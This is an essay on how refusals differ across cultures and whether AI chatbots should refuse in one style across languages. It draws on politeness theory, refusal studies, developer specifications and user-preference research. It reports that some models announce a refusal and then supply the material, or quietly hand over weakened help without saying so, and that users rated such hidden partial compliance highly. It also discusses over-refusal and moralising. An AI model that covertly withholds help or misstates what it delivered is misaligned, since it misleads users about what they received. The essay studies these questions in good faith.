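# Cultural differences in saying no and the idea of a single AI refusal style

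## What a refusal is and how it is studied

A refusal is a reply that turns down a request, offer or proposal, whether or not it contains the word "no". Linguists have studied refusals closely since the 1980s, in part because people speaking a second language often give offence when they refuse. Developers now train AI chatbots to refuse certain requests, and to do so in a preferred style. Refusal style covers how direct the refusal is, whether it includes an apology, reasons, moral comment or an alternative, and what order these parts come in. It is an open question whether one style can serve speakers of every language.

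Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a job reference falsely saying that they led a team of ten. The chatbot could reply, "I can't write that, because it isn't true." Or it could reply, "Employers often check these things, I'm afraid. Perhaps we could describe the projects you did work on?" The first reply is a direct refusal, because the chatbot says outright that it won't write the reference. The second is an indirect refusal, because the user has to infer this from the regret, the reason and the alternative.

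A user who grew up among people who express regret whenever they say no may well find the first reply rude, because it is short, opens with the no, and gives a reason that amounts to a remark about the user's honesty. A user accustomed to plain answers may find the second reply evasive and be unsure whether it was a refusal or career advice. They might answer "they won't check" and ask again. The chatbot could also write a truthful reference that leaves out the team, and never mention the change. This is a deflection, because it withholds the help without saying so. Felix-Brasdefer and Bardovi-Harlig (2010) remind language teachers in *I'm Sorry-Can I Think About It?* that what counts as an appropriate refusal may vary across cultures.

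### Refusing as a speech act

Philosophers of language, following J. L. Austin, call an utterance a speech act when a person does something in saying it, such as promising or apologising. Refusing passes the usual test because saying "I hereby refuse" is enough to refuse, whereas saying "I hereby convince you" is not enough to convince someone. The refusal also stands if the other person ignores it.

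A refusal always responds to something, normally a request, invitation, offer or suggestion, which the hearer is free to accept or decline. Accepting would create a commitment, and refusing prevents it. It matters in practice that a refusal is understood, because the asker may go on counting on the help until they recognise the no.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models and classified the 3,200 replies. Models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the material, or agree to help and then withhold it, so the researchers classified each reply by what it delivered rather than what it announced. The definition at the top of this section also classifies replies by what they deliver.

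### Face, and how heavy a refusal is

Most research on refusals uses the idea of face, the public self-image that a person claims in an interaction. Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) presents the best-known theory based on it. In this theory, positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both, since it rejects what the asker hoped for and blocks what they were about to do. Softening the refusal with an apology protects the asker's face but somewhat damages the speaker's own.

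How much softening does a given act need? Brown and Levinson add up three things:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D the social distance between the two people, P the hearer's power over the speaker, and R the degree of imposition, as their culture ranks it. As W rises, speakers move from bluntness to warmth, then to deference and apology, then to hinting, and finally to saying nothing. *Evaluating Six Measures of EFL Learners' Pragmatic Competence* (Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain, 1999) gives everyday values for the terms. Distance is high with a stranger and low with a housemate, an employer has power over an employee, and borrowing a dictionary is a small imposition, while asking for a Saturday to help with a house move is a large one. For refusals, R arguably works in reverse, since refusing to give up the Saturday needs little excuse, while refusing to lend the dictionary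 looks like a snub.

Brown and Levinson worked mainly from Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English, and offered their model as universal, a claim that later critics dispute. They held that speakers in every culture make the same calculation from social distance (D), relative power (P) and degree of imposition (R). If two cultures assign different values to these factors, their speakers will refuse the same request in different words even though they follow the same model. So even if the theory is right, it does not supply a universal refusal style.

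The formula carries over to AI only in part. A user has face, and a chatbot's refusal can threaten it. The values for social distance and power are much less clear. A chatbot might count as a stranger, or as something closer to a housemate for a person who talks to it every day. It might hold power over the user because it can withhold help, or the user might hold the power because they can close the window. Researchers can measure how users react, but they can't use the formula to settle these questions.

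### Taking a refusal apart

To compare refusals across languages, researchers need units smaller than the whole reply. They usually divide a refusal into semantic formulas, each of which serves one function, using a classification that Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published in 1990. CARLA's *Refusals*, a teaching page from a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, reproduces this classification.

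| Group | Semantic formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Performative verb | "I refuse" |
| Direct | Plain no, inability or unwillingness | "No"; "I can't" |
| Indirect | Regret | "I'm sorry" |
| Indirect | Wish | "I wish I could" |
| Indirect | Excuse, reason or explanation | "I have a headache" |
| Indirect | Alternative | "Why not ask Maria?" |
| Indirect | Condition for acceptance | "If you'd asked me last week" |
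| Indirect | Promise | "Next time, definitely" |
| Indirect | Principle or philosophy | "I never lend money to friends" |
| Indirect | Attempt to dissuade | Criticism, a warning, a guilt trip, letting the asker off the hook |
| Indirect | Acceptance that works as a refusal | A vague or listless yes |
| Indirect | Avoidance | Silence, a joke, a change of subject, "I'll think about it" |
| Adjunct | Positive opinion, empathy, pause filler, gratitude | "I'd love to"; "well"; "thank you" |

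Adjuncts accompany a refusal and cannot make one alone. "I'd love to", with nothing after it, is a yes.

*The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, by Takahashi and Beebe, shows how the coding works. A guest turns down dinner at a friend's house with "I'm sorry, I have theater tickets that night", then adds, "Maybe we could come by later". The reply contains three formulas in order: regret, excuse and alternative. None of them is direct, yet hardly anyone would miss the refusal.

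Takahashi and Beebe recorded the order and frequency of the formulas, and the content of some of them. Content matters because "I'm busy" and "I have three final exams tomorrow" both count as excuses, but the second is far more persuasive. Some coding required judgement. English speakers use "I'm sorry" for both apology and regret, while Japanese speakers use separate expressions. The researchers coded a Japanese learner's "I'm sorry" as regret, but acknowledged that the learner might be translating an apology.

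Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a threatening note to a neighbour. A typical reply might be, "I can't help with that. Threatening your neighbour is illegal and could make the dispute worse. I can help you write a complaint to your landlord instead." The first sentence is a direct formula. The second criticises the request and warns of consequences, both of which count as attempts to dissuade in the 1990 scheme. The third offers an alternative.

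This made-up reply matches what Li and colleagues found. About 90% of the refusals they coded were explicit. About 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited inability. The model offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and supplied some safer content in 39%. Two years earlier the reply would probably have begun with "I'm sorry", because OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, compared with 4% or fewer for those from early 2026. All of the prompts were harmful, so the figures may not fit the way models decline other requests, such as a task they lack the tools for.

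The chatbot's reply differs most from the theatre-tickets refusal in its reason. The guest cites a prior engagement, which implies no criticism of the invitation, whereas the chatbot judges the request itself. Most human refusals of the kind linguists collect rely on excuses. In Takahashi and Beebe's data, native speakers of both Japanese and American English gave between nine and ten excuses each across twelve situations. A chatbot has no prior engagements and can't honestly invent one. The labels of the 1990 scheme transfer to AI quite well, but the most common human way of softening a no is therefore largely unavailable to it.

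### Questionnaires and role plays

Researchers mostly gather refusals in two ways. One is the discourse completion test, a questionnaire that describes a situation and asks people to write what they would say. Takahashi and Beebe gave one to 80 people: 20 Japanese speakers answering in Japanese, 20 Americans answering in English, and 40 Japanese learners of English, half of them in Japan and half in the United States. Each person read twelve situations, such as a worker asking for a raise or a boss giving a party, and filled in a blank where only a refusal would fit. The questionnaire never used the word "refusal", to avoid steering the answers. The situations covered every combination of four prompts (request, invitation, offer, suggestion) and three kinds of asker (higher, equal or lower in status).

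In a role play, two people act out the situation. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain had 25 students at a Tokyo university perform eight scenes on videotape with a native English speaker. Each scene contained a request, a refusal and an apology. The students also took a written completion test at home, with a week to finish it.

The questionnaire records what people think they would say, in one turn, with time to compose it. The role play also records hesitation, tone and what happens when the other person doesn't give up. In *Non-native refusals*, Houck and Gass (1996) drew on both methods and identified three further classes of act: confirmation, agreement and the request for clarification, which makes sense only if someone is there to answer. Neither method covers refusals in ordinary life, where something is really at stake.

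Tests of chatbots resemble the questionnaire in format. Li and colleagues sent one written prompt and coded one written reply, though a chatbot's reply is its actual behaviour, while a person filling in a questionnaire is guessing what they would say. The situations are less similar. Only three of Takahashi and Beebe's twelve situations are requests. The other nine involve invitations, offers and suggestions, which chatbots seldom have to refuse. Nearly all the human material also assumes two people who will meet again.

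### Transfer and failure

Much of this work belongs to interlanguage pragmatics, the study of how second-language speakers perform and understand acts such as refusing. One of its main concepts is pragmatic transfer, which means carrying the speaking norms of a first language into another language. A Japanese learner in Takahashi and Beebe's study began declining an invitation to the boss's party with "I am very delighted and honored to be asked". The sentence is grammatical, but its formality comes from Japanese and sounds odd in American English.

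Takahashi and Beebe suspected that learners who speak better English transfer more from Japanese, because they are fluent enough to say in English what they would have said in Japanese. Their evidence is thin. Among learners in the United States, the advanced group followed the Japanese order of formulas in two situations and the weaker group in one. Among learners in Japan, the advanced group showed slightly less transfer than the weaker group, in four situations rather than five. Takahashi and Beebe relied mostly on tone, which they concede is hard to quantify. Still, the idea may be relevant to language models, which write fluently in dozens of languages. Models have no mother tongue, but English dominates the training data of many of them, and they can write a refusal in flawless Korean that follows English habits.

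Transfer can lead to pragmatic failure, where a hearer takes an utterance to mean something other than the speaker intended. Takahashi and Beebe retell a famous story about it. President Nixon asked the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Satō, to limit textile exports to the United States. Satō answered "Zensho shimasu", which an interpreter rendered literally as "I'll take care of it". From a Japanese politician the phrase is a polite no. Nothing happened, and Nixon was furious. (They date the exchange to 1974, two years after Satō left office, so the details deserve some doubt.)

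The linguist Jenny Thomas, who defined pragmatic failure in 1983, divided it into two kinds. In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker uses a phrase that carries a different force in the other language, as Satō's did in translation. In sociopragmatic failure, the speaker misjudges the social situation, such as how much deference a boss expects or whether a request was improper. A chatbot can fail in either way, and the remedies differ. A developer can fix a badly translated phrase by finding a better one. But if a chatbot lectures a user over a request that the user's community considers harmless, better phrasing won't help much, because someone first has to decide whose judgement of the request should count.

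### How a refusal style gets into a model

Developers train models to refuse mainly so that they will not help with harmful or inappropriate requests while staying useful for everything else. Models also decline requests they lack the tools or information to fulfill. Those reasons don't determine how a refusal is worded, which depends heavily on further training, in which a grader scores the model's replies against written criteria called a rubric. The grader can be a person, but because training involves enormous numbers of replies, it is often another language model, known as an LLM judge.

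In a common version of this training, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A rubric might give two points for saying plainly that the model won't do the task and one point for a useful alternative. The direct reply about the job reference would then get two points, and the indirect one would get one. A third reply, "I can't write that, but we could describe the projects you did work on", would get three. After many rounds, the model would tend to refuse in the third way, and it would do so in every language if the habit spread across languages. A rubric that rewarded regret and a tactful reason would give the same model a different refusal style.

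Developers do not necessarily choose every feature of how a model refuses. Li and colleagues could not tell whether developers deliberately removed apologies or whether the apologies disappeared as a side effect of training for something else.

How a grader interprets a rubric matters as much as the rubric's wording. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to apply their categories and compared its labels with those of human coders using kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 for whether a refusal was explicit, but 0.59 for whether the reply hinted that the user ought to do something better instead. Human raters also disagree on such questions. When three raters scored the appropriateness of the Tokyo students' written answers, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.16 to 0.30, compared with roughly 0.8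 for the videotaped role plays. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain drew those raters from a pool of five Americans and one Englishman, which is reasonable for judging students of English but would be a poor choice for judging a chatbot's refusals in Korean.

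## The case for one clear refusal style in every language

On this view, a chatbot should refuse the same way in every language. It should state outright that it won't do the task, give a short reason without moral comment, and offer whatever help it can. The arguments concern what developers owe users and what outsiders can check. Most of the premises come from AI companies' published documents about their own models, though the refusal rules in those documents don't require the same style in every language.

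### Knowing that the answer is no

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in Indonesian, to summarise a medicine leaflet. A safety rule stops the chatbot from giving doses, so it leaves out the maximum dose and adds that a pharmacist will be happy to advise. One user might take the remark as a refusal and go to a pharmacist, while another might take it as politeness and conclude that the leaflet sets no maximum. If the chatbot had said "I can't give doses", both would have known that the summary left them out.

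OpenAI already reasons this way about similar cases. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how its models should behave. In one example, a business has told the model to answer only in metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI counts giving kilometres without comment as a violation because it misleads the user. Similarly, if local law forces the model to leave something out, each affected reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

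A Japanese speaker who hears a polite hedge usually knows it means no, but this depends on both sides sharing the convention. Satō's answer to Nixon failed because the two sides didn't share it, and a chatbot seldom knows which conventions its user has. People write to chatbots in English from Lagos, Manila and Oslo, and many of them are using their second or third language. Hardly anyone will mistake an outright refusal for a yes, though some will find it rude.

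This is probably the best argument for a uniform style, but it only supports requiring every refusal to state unmistakably that help is missing. The placement of that statement, whether an apology comes before it, and how much explanation follows could still vary.

### The same treatment for everyone

If a chatbot refused English speakers plainly and Korean speakers with hints, the English speakers would know at once to look elsewhere, while some of the Korean speakers would spend another ten minutes rewording the question. That looks unfair. OpenAI's Model Spec has a fairness rule, which neither businesses nor users can switch off, that requires the model to apply the same standards across similar situations. Its example is a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, which should get the same mark whether the student's name is Mike or Maria.

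Adapting refusals to a culture also risks stereotyping, because it requires guessing the user's culture. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user in traditional dress asks for dinner ideas on a video call. OpenAI considers it presumptuous for the model to pick recipes that match the clothes. A woman from Birmingham who writes in Urdu may likewise not want the elaborate regrets that a model associates with Urdu speakers.

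Language is a better clue than clothing, however, because the user chose it for this conversation. OpenAI's fairness rule also requires the model to consider relevant context, so the disagreement is about whether language is relevant to how a refusal sounds. If "I can't help with that" sounds neutral in English but its Korean translation sounds curt, giving everyone the same sentence treats Korean speakers worse. Fairness clearly requires equal information and help, but it requires identical wording only if that wording has roughly the same effect everywhere, which would have to be tested with actual readers.

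### Refusals that outsiders can check

A single style is easier to test. If every refusal must say plainly that the model won't comply and include no moral comment, a tester can send the same thousand prompts in forty languages and count the failures. With a separate standard for each language, the tester would need forty rubrics and people qualified to write them. A developer could also excuse an evasive reply in Thai as local politeness, and few outsiders could dispute that.

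Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, his review of the first version, that publishing such a document lets people see whether a response was intended and whether the company has followed its own rules. OpenAI has published the prompts it uses to test how well its models follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) automated this kind of audit. It took developers' published behavioural rules, including rules against judgemental refusals, generated prompts to test each one, and used language models to judge the replies. It covered 16 models and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

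An audit like this can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. To apply "no judgemental language" to a Thai reply, somebody has to decide what sounds judgemental in Thai. If the grader goes by how the reply would sound in English, the forty scores aren't really comparable. The audit argument works much better for whether a reply admits to refusing than for whether it refuses politely.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of a refusal

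Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, when a full answer would include prohibited material, the model should usually explain briefly why it can't answer in full and then help as far as it safely can. When a user makes an illicit purpose explicit, the model should simply refuse, with something like "Sorry, I can't help with" followed by the topic. In both situations, the reply should never be preachy or comment on the model itself.

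In OpenAI's examples, a model asked for a graphic sex scene may reply that it can't write explicit sexual content, but "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" is a violation because the tone might seem judgemental. A model asked for racist jokes may say that it doesn't write content that insults people based on race, but it shouldn't say that it can't in good conscience condone racism. OpenAI also rules out "unfortunately I can't" and "I regret to inform you", although many of its approved replies begin with "Sorry".

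These distinctions depend on English. The sex-scene example depends largely on the difference between "can't" and "won't", and a translator would have to work out whether the nearest Turkish or Korean expressions differ in the same way. The distinction between a permitted "sorry" and a forbidden "I regret" is no easier to translate into Japanese, which has separate expressions for apology and regret.

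The refusal rule doesn't mention language or culture, but OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority, and the rule on refusal wording has the lowest, "guideline". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts hard boundaries, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, with defaults that give way to the user's wishes, such as the policy against abuse, which gives way when a user asks the model to roast them. The model may set a guideline aside because of contextual cues or background knowledge, without explicit instruction. OpenAI also says that localisation must never override anything above guideline level, which implies that it may override a guideline. The Model Spec therefore allows a model to refuse more gently in Korean than in English, as long as the model doesn't mislead the user.

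OpenAI does expect some local adaptation in sensitive replies. When a user seems suicidal, for example, any crisis resources should ideally suit the user's location. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes they describe mostly concern teenagers, though they also include a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes don't mention a new refusal style.

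Anthropic is looser about wording and sets no formula for refusing, but it is firm about openness. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, it asks Claude to be transparent when it declines, although Claude need not always give its reasons. Anthropic considers it a form of dishonesty to hand over a deliberately weakened result while pretending otherwise. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise, so they can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic lists lecturing, moralising and assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the faults of an over-cautious model. It also asks Claude, in general terms, to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Neither document commits its company to identical refusals in every language.

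### From a short apology to safe completions

Training can control a style much more tightly than these documents suggest. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI wanted to rely less on people's rankings of refusals, because errors in them could be expensive to correct. In one case, annotators had favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline number, which was no use to people in other countries.

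The researchers sorted requests by the kind of reply they should get. A request for bomb instructions called for a "hard refusal", meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't comply. A request about self-harm called for a "soft refusal", which also declined but included an apology that acknowledged the user's emotional state. The researchers then broke these ideals down into statements that a grader could mark true or false:

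- The reply contains an apology. This counts in favour of a hard refusal.
- The reply states that the model can't comply. This also counts in its favour.
- The reply uses judgemental language. This makes an otherwise correct refusal worse.
- The reply contains disallowed content. This makes it unacceptable.

An LLM judge estimated how likely each statement was to be true of a given reply, and the training score was a weighted sum:

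R = H + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each p is the judge's probability for one statement, each w is that statement's weight, and H is the score from a separate model that rates helpfulness. The researchers set the weights by generating good and bad replies and adjusting the weights until the good ones scored higher. With invented weights of +1 for an apology, +2 for a statement of inability and −2 for judgemental language, "Sorry, I can't help with that" adds 3 points, "I can't help with that" adds 2, and "Sorry, I can't help with anything so shameful" adds 1. On a measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline that used human feedback.

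In 2024, refusals were therefore scored partly on whether they apologised. But Li and colleagues found that by early 2026 OpenAI's models had almost stopped apologising when they refused. The preferred style changes quickly even in English, and a developer that used one style everywhere would apply each change to every language at once.

A larger change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenAI, explained that the company had traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This works badly when the intent is unclear, and in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be safe when a detailed one isn't. Under the new method, called safe completion, training is based on the safety of the model's reply instead of the user's intent. The reward is roughly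 the reply's safety multiplied by its helpfulness, so an unsafe reply earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it gives little help.

OpenAI wrote the new style into the Model Spec in September 2025 and expected it to make replies more helpful and more transparent. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. "Sorry, I can't help with that" meets the 2024 rules for a hard refusal, but it is now a violation if nothing follows it. The model should also offer help with an appeal or with finding a patient advocate.

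A safe completion is transparent only if it identifies what the model left out. OpenAI asks for a brief explanation, but one of the approved replies in its refusal section doesn't include one. A user asks for content that makes a competitor look bad, and the approved reply is an offer to write about the strengths of the user's own product. OpenAI presents this as assuming good intentions, which is reasonable, but the reply never declines the original request. A linguist using the 1990 scheme would code it as an alternative, which is a type of indirect refusal.

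### What users prefer

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*, compared four ways for a chatbot to decline: a brief denial with no reason, a factual explanation, an opinionated reply, and a diversion to something else. One of their two studies dealt with requests beyond the chatbot's technical abilities, and the other with requests its policies ruled out. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and least useful, and they generally liked the diversion.

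In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted three refusal types from this work and added a fourth. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each person asked four simulated chatbots two set questions each, imagining an innocent motive for one and a harmful motive for the other. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone hoping to turn the jokes against a particular group. One question in each pair got a full answer and the other got a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written both responses in advance.

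Each participant saw every type of refusal once. They rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and transparency. Half of the 3,840 replies they rated were refusals.

| Type of refusal | What the chatbot does | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Declines without elaboration | Worst, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use it again |
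| Explanation | Declines and gives the reason | In between, and relatively good for transparency |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | In between, slightly below explanation |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without saying that it is refusing | Best, with less than half the damage of a direct refusal |

Participants liked full answers best, even when the request had a harmful motive. Their ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what they had expected, and hardly at all on the motive.

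This result complicates the case for one clear style, because the refusal these Americans liked best, partial compliance, hid the fact that it was a refusal. It is a deflection in this report's terms, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating an "illusion of compliance". Redirection is the closest of the four types to the safe completions OpenAI now asks for, but it offers material on a safer topic, whereas a safe completion gives as much of the original answer as is safe. None of the four types combined a substantial partial answer with an open statement that something was missing.

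The ratings favor vague answers, so they can't support the case for telling users that something has been left out. A defender of transparency can fairly reply that the participants had nothing at stake. They rated each answer right after reading it, and none of them later tried to use the vague information and found that the important part was missing.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used people's own questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor had sent only one message. To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that was right 88% of the time on replies not used in training.

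Ordinary replies won 36% of comparisons. Technical refusals, such as those citing no access to live prices, won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals won 4%. After Pasch controlled for the models involved and for features such as length, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

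Much of this shows only that people would rather have an answer than not. The gap between ethical and technical refusals is more informative, because both withhold help. Pasch suggests that users take an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves, which would support the rule against lecturing. However, the two kinds of refusal also follow different prompts, and someone who asks for the gold price may mind a refusal less than someone who asks for an offensive joke. Replies that voiced an ethical reservation but still did the task won 38% of the time overall and 27% of the time against ordinary replies. Moral comment seems to lower a reply's win rate, but by far less than withholding help does.

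Pasch offers less evidence about wording. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate about 9 percentage points higher, while a similar increase in how closely the reply matched the prompt's topic went with a gain of 1.6 points. The extra length could come from reasons, alternatives, or repeated expressions of regret. Pasch didn't measure tone or politeness, so the result supports a long, apologetic refusal about as well as a plain one with a good explanation.

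Users also minded a refusal less when it seemed warranted. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as sensitive and 7% when it hadn't. Most ethical refusals (70%) were responses to unflagged prompts. Pasch cautions that reactions to refusals of sexual or violent content are likely to vary with cultural norms. If so, the same refusal, even perfectly translated, could seem justified in one country and overbearing in another.

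### Users in other countries and languages

None of these studies set out to compare languages. Zheng and colleagues warn that perceptions may differ across cultures and that readers should not assume the results apply universally. Pasch pooled all the comparisons and similarly warns that Chatbot Arena's visitors chose to take part and may not represent users in other cultures or languages.

Some of the findings probably apply across cultures. People in every country probably prefer a useful answer to a refusal. The dislike of a bare "I can't help with that" may be widespread too, since Japanese and American speakers in Takahashi and Beebe's study both gave plenty of excuses. However, an excuse to a friend serves a different purpose from an explanation of a safety rule.

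The ranking of the milder styles is much less certain. Even among Americans, explanation came out only slightly ahead of redirection, and a modest difference in how people interpret a stated reason could reverse the order in Seoul or Jakarta. To find out, researchers would need native speakers of each language to write refusals and other native speakers to rate them. They would also need to check whether readers noticed the refusal. Zheng and colleagues came close when they asked participants how far the chatbot had complied, but a better test would give people a task they would fail if they missed the refusal.

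If such a study found that Indonesian users disliked outright refusals and preferred hints, the argument from transparency would still hold, because the person with the medicine leaflet needs to know about the missing dose even if they dislike the phrasing. But a developer could no longer justify plain refusals in Indonesian by saying that users prefer them.

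## The case for following the refusal norms of each language

If Indonesian speakers find plain refusals rude, a developer could train the model to refuse in Indonesian as Indonesians do, and to follow local habits in Korean, Persian and every other language. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) similarly argue in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* that a translator should reproduce the social effect of a message, even if the wording has to change. Direct refusals can seem brusque in Japanese business, so an American manager's friendly "No, we can't do that" may need different wording in Japanese to stay friendly.

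Applied to a chatbot's own refusals, the argument goes like this:

1. A refusal rubric lists forms, such as a short apology, because the developer wants certain effects. The user should understand that the answer is no and shouldn't feel insulted.
2. The effect of a form depends on what the reader is used to.
3. Speakers of different languages are used to different forms.
4. So one list of forms can't have the same effects in every language.

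OpenAI's 2024 rubric already treats the form of a refusal as a means to an end. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* required a refusal to give bomb instructions to say outright that the model couldn't help, but made that statement only desirable in a reply about self-harm. Presumably a bare "I can't help with that" would hurt a person in distress more than someone asking about bombs. If a developer changes the form for different English readers, it seems odd to rule out changing it for Korean readers.

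Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire study provides a small example for the claim that effects depend on the reader. Americans who turned down a friend's dinner invitation typically opened with something positive, then expressed regret, gave an excuse and ended with thanks. Japanese speakers typically opened with an apology or a positive remark and went straight to the excuse. Takahashi and Beebe remark that opening with regret sounds a little abrupt to Americans, so even "I'm sorry" can seem curt if it comes too early. This is their own impression, as they didn't ask any Americans to rate the refusals. It also concerns invitations, where "I'd love to" is a natural opening, as it would not be for a chatbot refusing to help build a bomb.

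The argument also holds only if the differences between languages are large enough to change how readers react. Two groups can put the apology at different points in a refusal without either group minding the other's order.

### What Satō told Nixon

The standard example of one phrase having two effects is a story that the historical records don't support. In it, Prime Minister Satō says "Zensho shimasu" to President Nixon as a polite no, and Nixon takes it for a promise.

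The talks took place at the White House in November 1969, five years before the date Takahashi and Beebe give. In their version the interpreter says "I'll take care of it", but in the version Hinoki (2016) examined in *New Perspective on a Legend of Prime Minister Sato's Remark* the English is "I will do my best". Hinoki studied declassified documents in both languages and concluded that Satō never said "Zensho shimasu", though other remarks of his may have given Nixon the impression of a promise.

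The two governments' records of the conversation differ, as Ishii (石井, 2009) shows in *第2次日米繊維紛争（1969年‒1971年）*, a history of the textile dispute. In the American record, which the interpreter James Wickel wrote up, Satō vows to work hard for the agreement Nixon wants and adds "Please trust me". Nixon answers "Good enough" and they shake hands. In the Japanese record, Satō mentions many difficulties and asks Nixon to trust that he will do his best. Ishii notes that this closely resembles "Zensho shimasu" and wonders whether Japan's foreign ministry touched up the text. Ishii also sees little basis for the rumour of a bad translation, because Wickel regularly interpreted at important meetings between the two countries' leaders. Even so, Kakuei Tanaka, who succeeded Satō as prime minister, still thought in 1972 that Satō had said "Zensho shimasu".

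Satō had also apparently agreed to the terms before he arrived. Nixon received them in advance in a document the State Department later published as *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*. It called for a comprehensive agreement by the end of the year, for which Satō would hold himself personally responsible. In a covering note, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, described the textile section as "pre-arranged with Prime Minister Sato". Schaller, in *The Nixon 'Shocks' And U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations*, reports that a member of Kissinger's staff found Satō's answer at the summit "a bit Delphic", but that Nixon and Kissinger were certain he had agreed. According to Schaller, Satō had accepted the limits without consulting the manufacturers and ministries whose cooperation he needed.

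*Nixon blamed Prime Minister Sato for textile talks breakdown in '71* (The Japan Times, 2014) reports that Nixon sent Satō a strongly worded letter about the failed talks in March 1971. Nixon was angry, but probably about a broken promise. Ishii concludes that Satō gave his word and couldn't keep it. *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (The Japan Times, 2011), which covers another set of declassified papers, also describes an agreement that Satō failed to honour. Historians can still argue about how firm his words were, since the two records disagree, but the episode is a poor example of a misheard refusal.

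The argument from form and effect loses its most famous illustration here, but its premises are unaffected. Tenzer and colleagues offer a more ordinary example. Asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock, an American employee might say "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal doubt with a phrase that literally means "It is possible". This is also only an illustration, and data would be better evidence.

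### Taarof

Persian speakers in Iran practice taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people offer things they may not expect others to accept and decline things they may well want. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver might say "Be my guest this time". A foreign passenger might say thank you and get out, but an Iranian would know to insist on paying. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first and accept later. A first "no" in taarof may therefore not be final, and accepting an offer right away can be rude.

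*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of this etiquette with 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, including gifts, payments and compliments. Each scenario gives a setting, roles for the user and the model, some context and the user's opening line. It also has an expected response, which the researchers took from academic and cultural references and didn't show the model. Five native speakers reviewed the material.

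Iranian norms call for taarof in about 70% of the scenarios, and in the rest it would be out of place. In one of these, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who would seem disrespectful if they declined. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the scenario's expectation, and its verdicts matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

The researchers tested five models and gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. Heritage speakers are people who learned a language from their family, usually while growing up in another country.

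| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, a small version of Llama 3, and Dorna, a Llama variant with extra training on Persian text. All five date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

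Even these models could follow taarof better than their English replies suggested. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. On scenarios that call for taarof, adding twelve worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37% to 58%. Training it on pairs of good and bad replies raised its score to 79%, close to that of native speakers. Its score on the other scenarios also rose, from 63% to 70%, so the training didn't simply make it decline everything. Developers could probably train a model to follow a local norm.

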